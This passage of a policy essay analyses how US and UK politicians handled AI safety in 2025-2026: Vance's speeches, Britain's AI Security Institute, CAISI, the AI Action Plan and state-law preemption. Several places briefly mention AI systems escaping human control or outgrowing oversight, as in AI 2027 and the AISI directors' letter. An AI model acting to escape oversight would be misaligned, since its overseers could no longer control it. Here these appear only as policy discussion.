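Vance later gave further reasons for optimism about AI and jobs. In March 2025, at a summit organised by Andreessen Horowitz, he argued that bank tellers had lost some work to cash machines but that innovation eventually creates better-paid jobs, according to Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*. *VP JD Vance “Optimistic” About AI Automating US Jobs* (Singh, 2025) reported his argument in July that if robots were taking everyone's jobs, output per worker would be soaring, but it was "flatlining". This is good evidence that mass replacement had not started. It is weaker as a forecast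 because, like judging future AI by the chatbots of 2023, it assumes that future AI will resemble past AI.

### The argument about incumbents

Vance came closest to an argument against safety rules in particular when he asked who was demanding regulation most aggressively. He had put a similar case to the Senate in July 2024. In Paris it went roughly like this:

1. The people who most want regulation are "very often" those who already lead the market.
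2. Restricting AI now would unfairly benefit them.
3. So when a market leader asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

The evidence for the first step of Vance's argument was mixed. Large companies had already opposed California's safety bill. At the summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*.

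Whether rules favour incumbents depends on how legislators write them. Vance best supported his argument elsewhere in the speech, where he described small firms facing "endless legal compliance costs" under European privacy law. Biden's high computing threshold had spared most small firms similar costs.

Vance's concluding question is sensible, but a rule could serve both the public and the company. A large drug company may be glad that clinical trials are too expensive for its smaller rivals, and the trials still keep dangerous drugs off the market. To make a case against safety rules, Vance would have had to add that the danger is too small for the public to gain much from them. The sceptics had been defending that forecast since 2023, but Vance did not state it.

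He also didn't ask the same question about companies that oppose rules. He promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". Andreessen and Horowitz, who stood to gain from light regulation, used the term "little tech" for start-ups.

### Two European laws

Vance's examples of bad regulation were two EU laws that are not about AI. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms deal with illegal content and wider risks such as disinformation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The EU adopted both before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Vance did not mention the AI Act, which had come into force six months earlier and contains the EU's rules for the most powerful models.

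Vance objected to the EU's Digital Services Act as censorship. He said that stopping adults from seeing opinions a government considers misinformation was very different from keeping predators away from children online. He also objected to the cost of the GDPR, and said some firms had blocked European users to avoid it.

Vance's two complaints are in tension. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they fall on incumbents. When Vance said the law troubled "many of our most productive tech companies", he was defending the kind of company whose motives he questioned a few minutes later.

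Vance's objections make more sense as trade grievances, which he would have had even if nobody had ever warned of an AI catastrophe. He said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". According to the Los Angeles Times, he had already suggested rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's platform X.

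Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that AI "has to be safe" but also promised to cut red tape. She and Vance were closer on the burden of regulation than the coverage suggested.

### What he said about danger

Vance used the word "safety" five times: once for the summit's old title, twice for the rules that incumbents ask for, once to mock it and once to make a concession. He never mentioned extinction, biological weapons or loss of control, so he neither estimated those risks nor rebutted anyone else's estimates.

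People remember Vance's mocking line that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." It comes in a passage about energy, and he went on to say that the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories. His claim that worry does not win a race can be true however dangerous the technology is, and a country could build power plants and test its models at the same time.

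Vance twice accepted that AI could be dangerous. He promised to stop adversaries from acquiring "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", so he evidently believed they existed or soon would. He closed with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like it are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and he put AI among the things that "could be conceived of as dangerous". He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

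The comparison with a sword covers misuse well, but it leaves out Bengio's worry that AI, unlike a sword, could act against the person using it.

In Paris, Vance said that safety was the wrong priority and that some of the people asking for it had suspect motives. He did not say that the forecast was wrong, although a summit with the slogan "not science fiction" would have been a receptive audience for that claim. His next long interview on the subject suggests that he did not consider the point too obvious to mention.

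### What he said later

Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Vance in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. The episode came out on 21 May 2025, according to Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a forecasters' scenario in which AI systems improve themselves rapidly and escape human control. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, but he did not call the scenario absurd.

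A year later, Vance still sounded uneasy about AI. When the Pope published an encyclical warning that AI could lead to "new forms of slavery", Vance told NBC News that it sounded "very profound", according to *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. He told Air Force Academy graduates that his biggest worry about AI was "how it will change warfare" and that people should keep making the moral decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *JD Vance Tells Air Force Grads They Can't Boo Him*.

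Vance openly rejected the forecast of catastrophe in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for the industry to slow down, and a researcher had left the company warning that AI might kill everyone. Vance told the New York Post on 14 September that he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, and that he was far more concerned about a slow erosion of privacy than about killer robots. *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea* (Arvinte, 2026) also reports that he suspected the companies of wanting regulation that would shield them from antitrust law. Oxford scholars had suggested after Paris that antitrust enforcement would show whether his worry about incumbents was sincere, but in September he invoked antitrust against companies agreeing to slow down.

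*JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance that week called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". Yet at an event in Los Angeles he excused Amodei, the most prominent person making those requests. He said people who knew Amodei had told him that the man was earnest: "It's not about regulatory capture; he genuinely cares about this." NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes his advice to AI companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop". Otherwise, he said, they should give other businesses the tools to defend themselves. He complained that companies desperate for protection against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models could not get access to that protection.

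Amodei's sincerity doesn't refute the argument about incumbents, because an honest person can propose a rule that happens to favour his own company. But Vance could no longer use that argument to explain why Amodei was worried. Telling a company to stop building something would also be a strange reply if the thing were harmless. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te* contrasts Vance, who was willing to consider the risk, with Trump, who had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax that same week.

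*AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Vance was dismissing fears of AI turning on humanity, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films, while warning that frontier models already posed serious cybersecurity risks. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, treated this half-sceptical stance as a model for Republicans looking beyond Trump. Vance had an electoral reason to sound concerned without promising rules that his party's donors disliked, so his statements may not fully reflect what he believed.

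On 1 December 2026, at Samford University in Alabama, Vance said that superintelligence would be "just fine" on the condition that "man must be in control of the robots, not the other way around". Safety researchers disagree about whether people can keep that control. He also now asked Congress for a law to protect free speech from AI. Free speech had been one of his four points in Paris, although The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* suggested that this was his first stand on it in the AI era. He was gloomier about jobs than he had been in Paris, where he had promised higher wages. He still denied that robots would take all the work, but according to CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026), he warned that they could reduce Americans to wage slaves in their own country.

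Vance publicly rejected the forecast nineteen months after the Paris speech. In the interview closest to the speech, he had treated loss of control as a real possibility. Growth, trade and rivalry with China account for most of what he said in Paris. His suspicion of incumbents came from the claim that the danger was overstated, and it let him oppose safety rules in the public interest without saying whether the danger was real.

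## Britain renames its AI Safety Institute

Within five weeks in early 2025, Britain's Labour government published a growth plan for AI, refused to sign the Paris summit statement, and renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it had inherited from Rishi Sunak's Conservatives.

The growth plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, came out on 13 January, a week before Trump's inauguration. Ministers wanted more AI in public services and "AI growth zones" around the country, Thian reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Labour had adopted the language of opportunity before Trump cancelled Biden's AI order and before JD Vance used that language in Paris.

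On 11 February, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement. The British government had concerns about national security and "global governance", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. It objected that the text covered these subjects too little, whereas the Americans reportedly disliked the language on multilateralism and inclusivity. The British objection is nearly the opposite of the claim that AI's dangers are overstated, because Britain wanted more on national security in a text that left out weapons and loss of control.

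Britain may also have refused to sign in order to stay close to Trump, and Washington was unlikely to resent a complaint about national security. But the complaint is consistent with the AISI's change of name. Three days after Britain refused, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, that AISI would become the AI Security Institute.

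### What changed, and what Kyle said did not

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for the announcement, ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. On 24 February, Kyle explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, and in a written statement to Parliament. He and his department described four changes:

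- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes involving AI, including the making of child sexual abuse images.
- AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and with national security bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.
- It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.
- It would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not anyone could download them.

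On the last of these, Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". He named no country, but he wrote a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and praised American companies in his statement for taking security risks seriously, so he probably had Chinese models in mind.

Kyle also insisted that AISI's work "won't change". Kyle (2025) said in the written statement *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff "have always focussed on". AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that the institute had focused on security from the start.

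This was mostly true. Kyle said in his letter that the staff already worked closely with the defence laboratory, so that link was not entirely new. But AISI's founding paper had included bias among the subjects of its first tests. Either the staff had never done much work on bias, as Kyle implied, or he was ending it.

The press release did not mention loss of control, but Kyle addressed it on 24 February. Citing the International AI Safety Report led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote in both texts that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said nobody yet knew how large these risks were, and that the country could not safely ignore them. Kyle thus kept loss of control from the 2023 agenda and dropped discrimination and ethics, whereas the Paris organisers had dropped loss of control and kept the other two, at least on paper.

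### Staff, money and research

AISI had 23 technical researchers in its early months. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, by AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), gives a figure of over a hundred technical experts. Some of this growth may have come before the renaming, but a government that had lost interest in testing would not have kept so many specialists.

AISI also survived a change of prime minister. Andy Burnham, also Labour, took office in July 2026, and his government broke up AISI's parent department that month, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026). But Burnham kept AISI and publicly credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. British politicians did not treat AISI as the other party's project, whereas Trump had treated Biden's AI order that way.

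The autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The money was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised to unlock AI's opportunities "in every postcode", help British AI companies grow, and keep the country safe. Although safety came last in that list, AI security received more than £415 million, over three times what ministers set aside for spreading AI's benefits around the country. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart received about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

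techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had itself asked for more funding for AISI. Industry pressure therefore did not always run against safety work in Britain, although companies can easily support a body that has no power to stop them releasing a model.

AISI also continued to work on loss of control. Its directors warned Burnham about this risk on 29 November 2026 in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current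 safety techniques have "significant limitations". Their staff had also been measuring how long a hacking task AI could complete on its own. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Most of this evidence dates from late 2026, after a series of AI incidents and under a different prime minister, so it can't establish what Kyle believed in February 2025. His letter to Onwurah is better evidence of that. But the later evidence is consistent with the letter and not with the view that "security" was a polite way to stop discussing safety.

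### Why change the name?

Kyle himself justified the change in terms of growth. According to the press release, a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI and so encourage people to use it. In his statement to Parliament, he wrote that none of the Opportunities Action Plan was possible unless Britain could reduce AI's risks. This reasoning explains why the government wanted to talk about AISI so soon after the plan, but not why the institute needed a new name. The word "safety" should reassure people about as well as "security" does, and ending work on bias does not obviously make anyone more willing to use AI.

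Others saw American influence in the renaming. Thian mentioned it alongside the joint refusal in Paris and Vance's line there about "hand-wringing". The institute's promise to stay out of free speech fits this explanation, because Vance had complained about bias and free speech in Paris, and an institute that tests models for help with biological weapons would not normally need to make such a promise. Vance's speech cannot have started the process, since three days is too short to plan a new team and negotiate an agreement with Anthropic, but Trump's election in November could have. Kyle did not mention American wishes, but he would have had little reason to admit to them. Britain was not copying the American institute, which kept "safety" in its name until June.

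Any American goodwill Kyle may have hoped to earn did not last. The Trump administration later blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In October 2026, Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Kyle also told Onwurah that the change met "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no poll. He could have better defended the narrower remit by arguing that AISI would be harder to portray as a censor once it stopped working on bias and speech.

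The narrower remit left a gap in work on bias. Kyle pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination, and to its efforts to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither is an obvious substitute for having specialists test frontier models for bias. The Register, a technology news site quoted by Thian, joked that Britons could now have racist AI as long as they did not use it for terrorism or sex crimes.

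The agreement with Anthropic, announced the same day, is the weakest explanation for the new name. It came from the government's new Sovereign AI unit and covered the use of AI in public services and science. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just criticised the Paris summit and had no evident reason to want "safety" removed. But the agreement did mean the government was seeking business partnerships with a company whose models it tested.

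### The AI Now Institute's criticism

The AI Now Institute, which was critical of the attention paid to existential risk, was also concerned about the new focus. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to the military use of frontier AI. She warned that such models have their own security weaknesses and that an adversary might extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

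Kyle did not mention this criticism on 24 February, but he told Onwurah that the defence laboratory was helping to assess what advanced models could do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. This partly answers Khlaaf's first worry, because studying whether a model could help to make a weapon is different from approving it for the armed forces. He said little to address the concern about independence, and his written statement described AISI's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading AI companies.

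*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, later supported her point about independence. It said that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to a model before release or action when its staff and a company disagree about safety. The temporary loss of access to American models had already shown how fragile this arrangement was.

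### The bill that did not come

A law could have given AISI, or a separate regulator, a right of access. Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but had not introduced a bill to create them by early December 2026.

That autumn, at Labour's annual conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the position. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without a licence, but the law does not forbid training.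 It also would not stop a developer who had paid for every licence from building a dangerous model.

Narayan sounded more willing on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he proposed strengthening a cyber security bill already before Parliament to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that any reporting duty might fall only on essential services that suffered an incident, not on AI companies.

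On 18 November, the Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in British safeguards. To close them, the committee proposed a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be able to pause risky training, demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, and ban a model's deployment.

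Two days later, the government stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply to another committee, which had asked for a comprehensive AI law. On 30 November, Burnham said that international principles should come before a British law. He hoped the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, would agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. He accepted that the cyber security bill did not fully deal with AI but set no timetable for another bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

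Burnham was delaying even though he thought the danger was real. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day, he said that AI able to improve itself without human control was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". One practical reason to seek international agreement, according to the Commons committee, is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. But Britain could still regulate the models that companies offer there, as the committee proposed.

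The claim that AI's risks were overstated explains very little of what Britain did. Kyle renamed the institute while telling Parliament that AI itself might become dangerous, and Burnham put off a law while warning of the same thing more urgently. The government probably changed the name because it wanted growth and a remit that was easier to defend. Concern about relations with Trump may have contributed, especially to the promise about free speech. Party politics was the most likely driver in Washington, but it had little to do with Britain's decision, since Labour kept an institute that its opponents had founded.

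## US policy from February to December 2025

On 3 June 2025, less than four months after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

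Lutnick was accusing his predecessors of using security as a pretext. The institute was an odd target for that complaint, because the Biden administration had created it mainly to produce knowledge about AI, and Lutnick did not name a standard that had held any company back. His accusation did not imply that the security risks were unreal, and he kept the institute's work on them.

### CAISI's new tasks

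CAISI stayed inside NIST. According to the Department of Commerce, it would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and check foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to control or spy on a system. The department did not list the old institute's work on privacy, discrimination and the authentication of AI-generated content.

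Lutnick came closest to claiming that AI's risks were overstated when he used the word "demonstrable." The word could exclude loss of control, which Anne Bouverot had kept out of the Paris summit for lack of evidence. But Lutnick gave his three risks only as examples. He also did not seem to require that a danger had already caused a disaster, since models are tested for help with biological weapons to find out whether they can provide it before anyone uses them that way.

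CAISI also received a diplomatic task, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This matches JD Vance's complaints in Paris about European law, and the reason for it does not depend on how dangerous AI is. The task could conflict with CAISI's testing work, because if CAISI found a dangerous capability in an American model, the same staff might have to persuade other governments not to regulate that model.

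Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The first view is more accurate about testing, which CAISI later extended to unreleased models from more companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Carvao's view fits the institute's new diplomatic task and the loss of its work on discrimination.

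### The G7 statement

Two weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Kananaskis, Canada. In their statement on "AI for Prosperity", the G7 (2025) leaders promised to speed up the use of AI in public services, help small businesses adopt it, meet its demand for energy and widen access in poorer countries. The statement does not use the word "safety", and "safe" appears only once, in the title of a 2024 plan on AI at work. The only risks the leaders named were "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", which they described as a concern of developing countries.

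Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted 47 commitments on AI in the statement from the 2025 G7 summit in Canada, only eight of which recognised any risk. At the 2018 summit, also in Canada, 21 of 24 did. Kirton's count for 2018 is generous, because it must include some commitments that were mainly about training workers or promoting investment, and none of those he lists from 2018 concerned catastrophe. Kirton describes Trump as "fully on board" at both summits, so Trump's presence alone did not prevent the G7 from discussing risk.

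In 2023, the G7 produced a code of conduct that, as Kraus notes, covered biological threats and models that copy themselves. The leaders did not withdraw that code in 2025, and in an annex they promised to "raise awareness" of the system through which companies report on how they follow it.

The G7 statement is poor evidence of what the leaders believed, because they needed a text that everyone would accept and Canada had chosen adoption as the theme. At least one government that took loss of control seriously was willing to leave it out of the statement. Britain agreed to the text less than four months after its technology secretary told Parliament that the country could not safely ignore risks from the models themselves.

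Kraus found the same emphasis elsewhere. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act, and NATO planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need. These moves had more to do with military competition and the cost of regulation than with forecasts of catastrophe. Some work on risk continued, including a first AI dialogue between Britain and China.

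### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Congress had passed no broad law on AI, and states had been writing their own. House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget measure that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, the use of federal power to override or block state laws.

Under the Senate text released on 5 June by the Commerce Committee and its chair, Senator Ted Cruz, states would have had to hold off regulating AI for ten years to receive a share of $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a later draft put the broadband programme's whole $42 billion at risk. Her statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill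 in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the measure's opponents.

Supporters of the moratorium said that a patchwork of state laws was slowing the industry and helping China. Republican opponents worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most important of them, was concerned about the moratorium's effect on state laws protecting consumer privacy and children's safety online, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports. She agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain laws, then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision.

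Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass such protections. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she said, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee is a center of country music, mentioned children, as well as entertainers whose voices and faces AI can imitate.

Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* identifies Thom Tillis, a Republican, as the lone dissenter. The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that Cruz voted against his own plan once he knew he had lost. Other supporters probably did the same.

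The vote showed that the Republican Party had not agreed to leave AI alone, even though the president and much of the industry favoured lighter rules. It doesn't show that Republican senators feared a catastrophe, because the reported objections were about harms voters could already see and about who should make the rules. Nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force, and Reason counted almost 1,000 more proposals.

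### The AI Action Plan

Three weeks later, on 23 July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had requested in Order 14179. It carries the names of his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, his AI and crypto adviser, David Sacks, and his acting national security adviser, Marco Rubio. Its 28 pages cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Each column below is a separate list.

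| Removed or marked for removal | Kept or added |
| --- | --- |
| Federal rules and guidance that "unnecessarily hinder" AI | CAISI-led tests of frontier models for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons risks |
| References to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Tests of rival countries' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour |
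| Some federal AI funding for states with "burdensome" AI laws | Biosecurity rules requiring federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers |
| Federal Trade Commission actions that "unduly burden AI innovation" | Research on interpretability, control and robustness |
| Environmental permitting rules that slow the building of data centres | Plans for responding to AI failures, and a centre for sharing information about AI security threats |

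The first column is mostly about regulatory burden and ideology. The advisers wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", whereas in January the White House had called the order's own requirements burdensome. The new complaint is easier to defend, because reporting rules can lead to stricter ones, but it implies that much of the burden had not yet arrived. The budget office had meanwhile replaced Biden's memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers credited it with "reducing onerous rules".

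They also quoted Vance's warning in Paris that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents", a charge that does not appear in the White House's January texts. Yet the proposed review of the Federal Trade Commission's work could also benefit incumbents. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, noted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025) that many of the largest investors in AI were fighting the commission over antitrust and other matters.

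The changes to NIST's framework separated two agendas that the Biden administration had combined. The advisers wanted to delete three politically contested subjects, but they did not propose withdrawing the framework or ending NIST's work on security. They also asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, so testing would still be partly political. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on infrastructure permits, exports of American AI, and "woke" models in government. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, usually sympathetic to deregulation, doubted that officials could turn ideological neutrality into an enforceable rule.

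### What the safety measures imply

America's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". According to the plan, American models led the world, so testing them would show what adversaries would soon have. A government can therefore want safety testing because it helps the country compete with rivals, while also wanting companies to move faster.

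The biosecurity measures go further than testing. The advisers wanted an enforced screening requirement, explicitly rejecting "voluntary attestation", and wanted DNA suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The duty would fall on research institutions and, through them, on their suppliers, and would require nothing of AI developers.

The passage on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output, is more surprising. The advisers wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which can make their behaviour hard to predict. The White House now accepted that people can own a model without understanding it, whereas Marc Andreessen had dismissed the danger partly because AI is code that people own and control. It proposed a programme under the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to study interpretability, control (keeping a system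 within set limits) and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a system fail.

The stated purpose was military. Commanders can't rely on a system in a life-or-death situation if they can't predict what it will do. That justifies funding the research even if AI never threatens humanity, so the passage doesn't prove that the advisers feared losing control, though the same research would be needed if they did. In the introduction, they also called for "constant vigilance" against misuse, theft and "emerging and unforeseen risks", but did not mention human extinction.

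All of these were recommendations. The advisers wanted frontier tests "in partnership with" developers and did not bring back the reporting requirement that had lapsed in January, so a company could still refuse testing. CAISI's budget was still small in late 2026, which suggests that testing was not among the administration's highest priorities. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called the plan a "giveaway to Big Tech" that put profits ahead of public safety. His criticism is fair regarding the lack of obligations, but it leaves out the biosecurity and testing measures.

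### The order against state laws

The advisers had said that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December, was less accommodating to the states. In November he had launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists the mission among the year's other federal actions on AI.

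*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gives three objections to state laws. It says that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. Trump named only one law, a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results.

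A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump relied mainly on lawsuits and money:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally.
- States with such laws would lose access to broadband money left over for purposes other than building networks, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
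- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. It was not to override state protections for children, which answered part of Blackburn's objection in July, or most state rules on data centres and states' own use of AI. He made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. The provision on disclosure could threaten state laws that make developers report on dangerous capabilities, although a national reporting standard could restore some of what ended with Biden's order. Trump did not say what companies would have to report.

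John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that the order did not "identify any legal authority" for the president to preempt state laws (EPIC, *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation*, 2025). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the order. Its praise in *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework* (Mahmood, 2025) concerns the threat from states that "mandate ideological outcomes", which is again unrelated to catastrophe.

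At the signing, Trump said the AI race would have only one winner, probably the United States or China, and that "right now, we're winning by a lot", according to LatestLY's *Right Now, We're Winning by a Lot*. If so, the state laws already in force had not done much damage. Trump could reasonably argue for a single national standard because hundreds more state laws were on the way, but that would not show how strict the standard should be.

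Growth, rivalry with China and hostility to rules on bias and speech are enough to explain these decisions. Lutnick, Trump and his advisers did not justify them by claiming that warnings of catastrophe were false. They treated AI-assisted weapons and cyber-attacks as real possibilities, but said almost nothing about loss of control. They may not have believed in that risk, or may have been reluctant to raise a subject that could lead to regulation. The people who wrote the Action Plan may also have had disagreements that do not appear in it, since Sacks argued publicly the following month that the forecasts had failed.

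## GPT-5 and the White House claim that the warnings had failed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan. That Saturday David Sacks, a co-author of the plan, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, then called the "notion of imminent AGI" a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

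Two of Trump's advisers were now saying publicly that the forecasts of catastrophe were wrong, and they could cite a new model, GPT-5, as evidence. Trump had not made that claim in his January orders.

### What Sacks argued

GPT-5 disappointed many people. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called it "a significant step along the path to AGI", but early users shared examples of its basic mistakes, such as a mislabelled map of the United States (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, *Is AI hitting a wall?*, Financial Times, 2025). New Scientist wrote that AI progress was slowing down, and the New Yorker asked whether AI might not get much better (Obsolete, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*).

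Sacks did not say that progress had stopped. In the full post, which the economist Tyler Cowen republished in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, he praised "strong improvement" across the leading companies. His target was the forecast of a rapid take-off, in which one AI improves itself so fast that it soon leaves all others behind. He gave three pieces of evidence against it:

- The leading models had similar scores on benchmarks.
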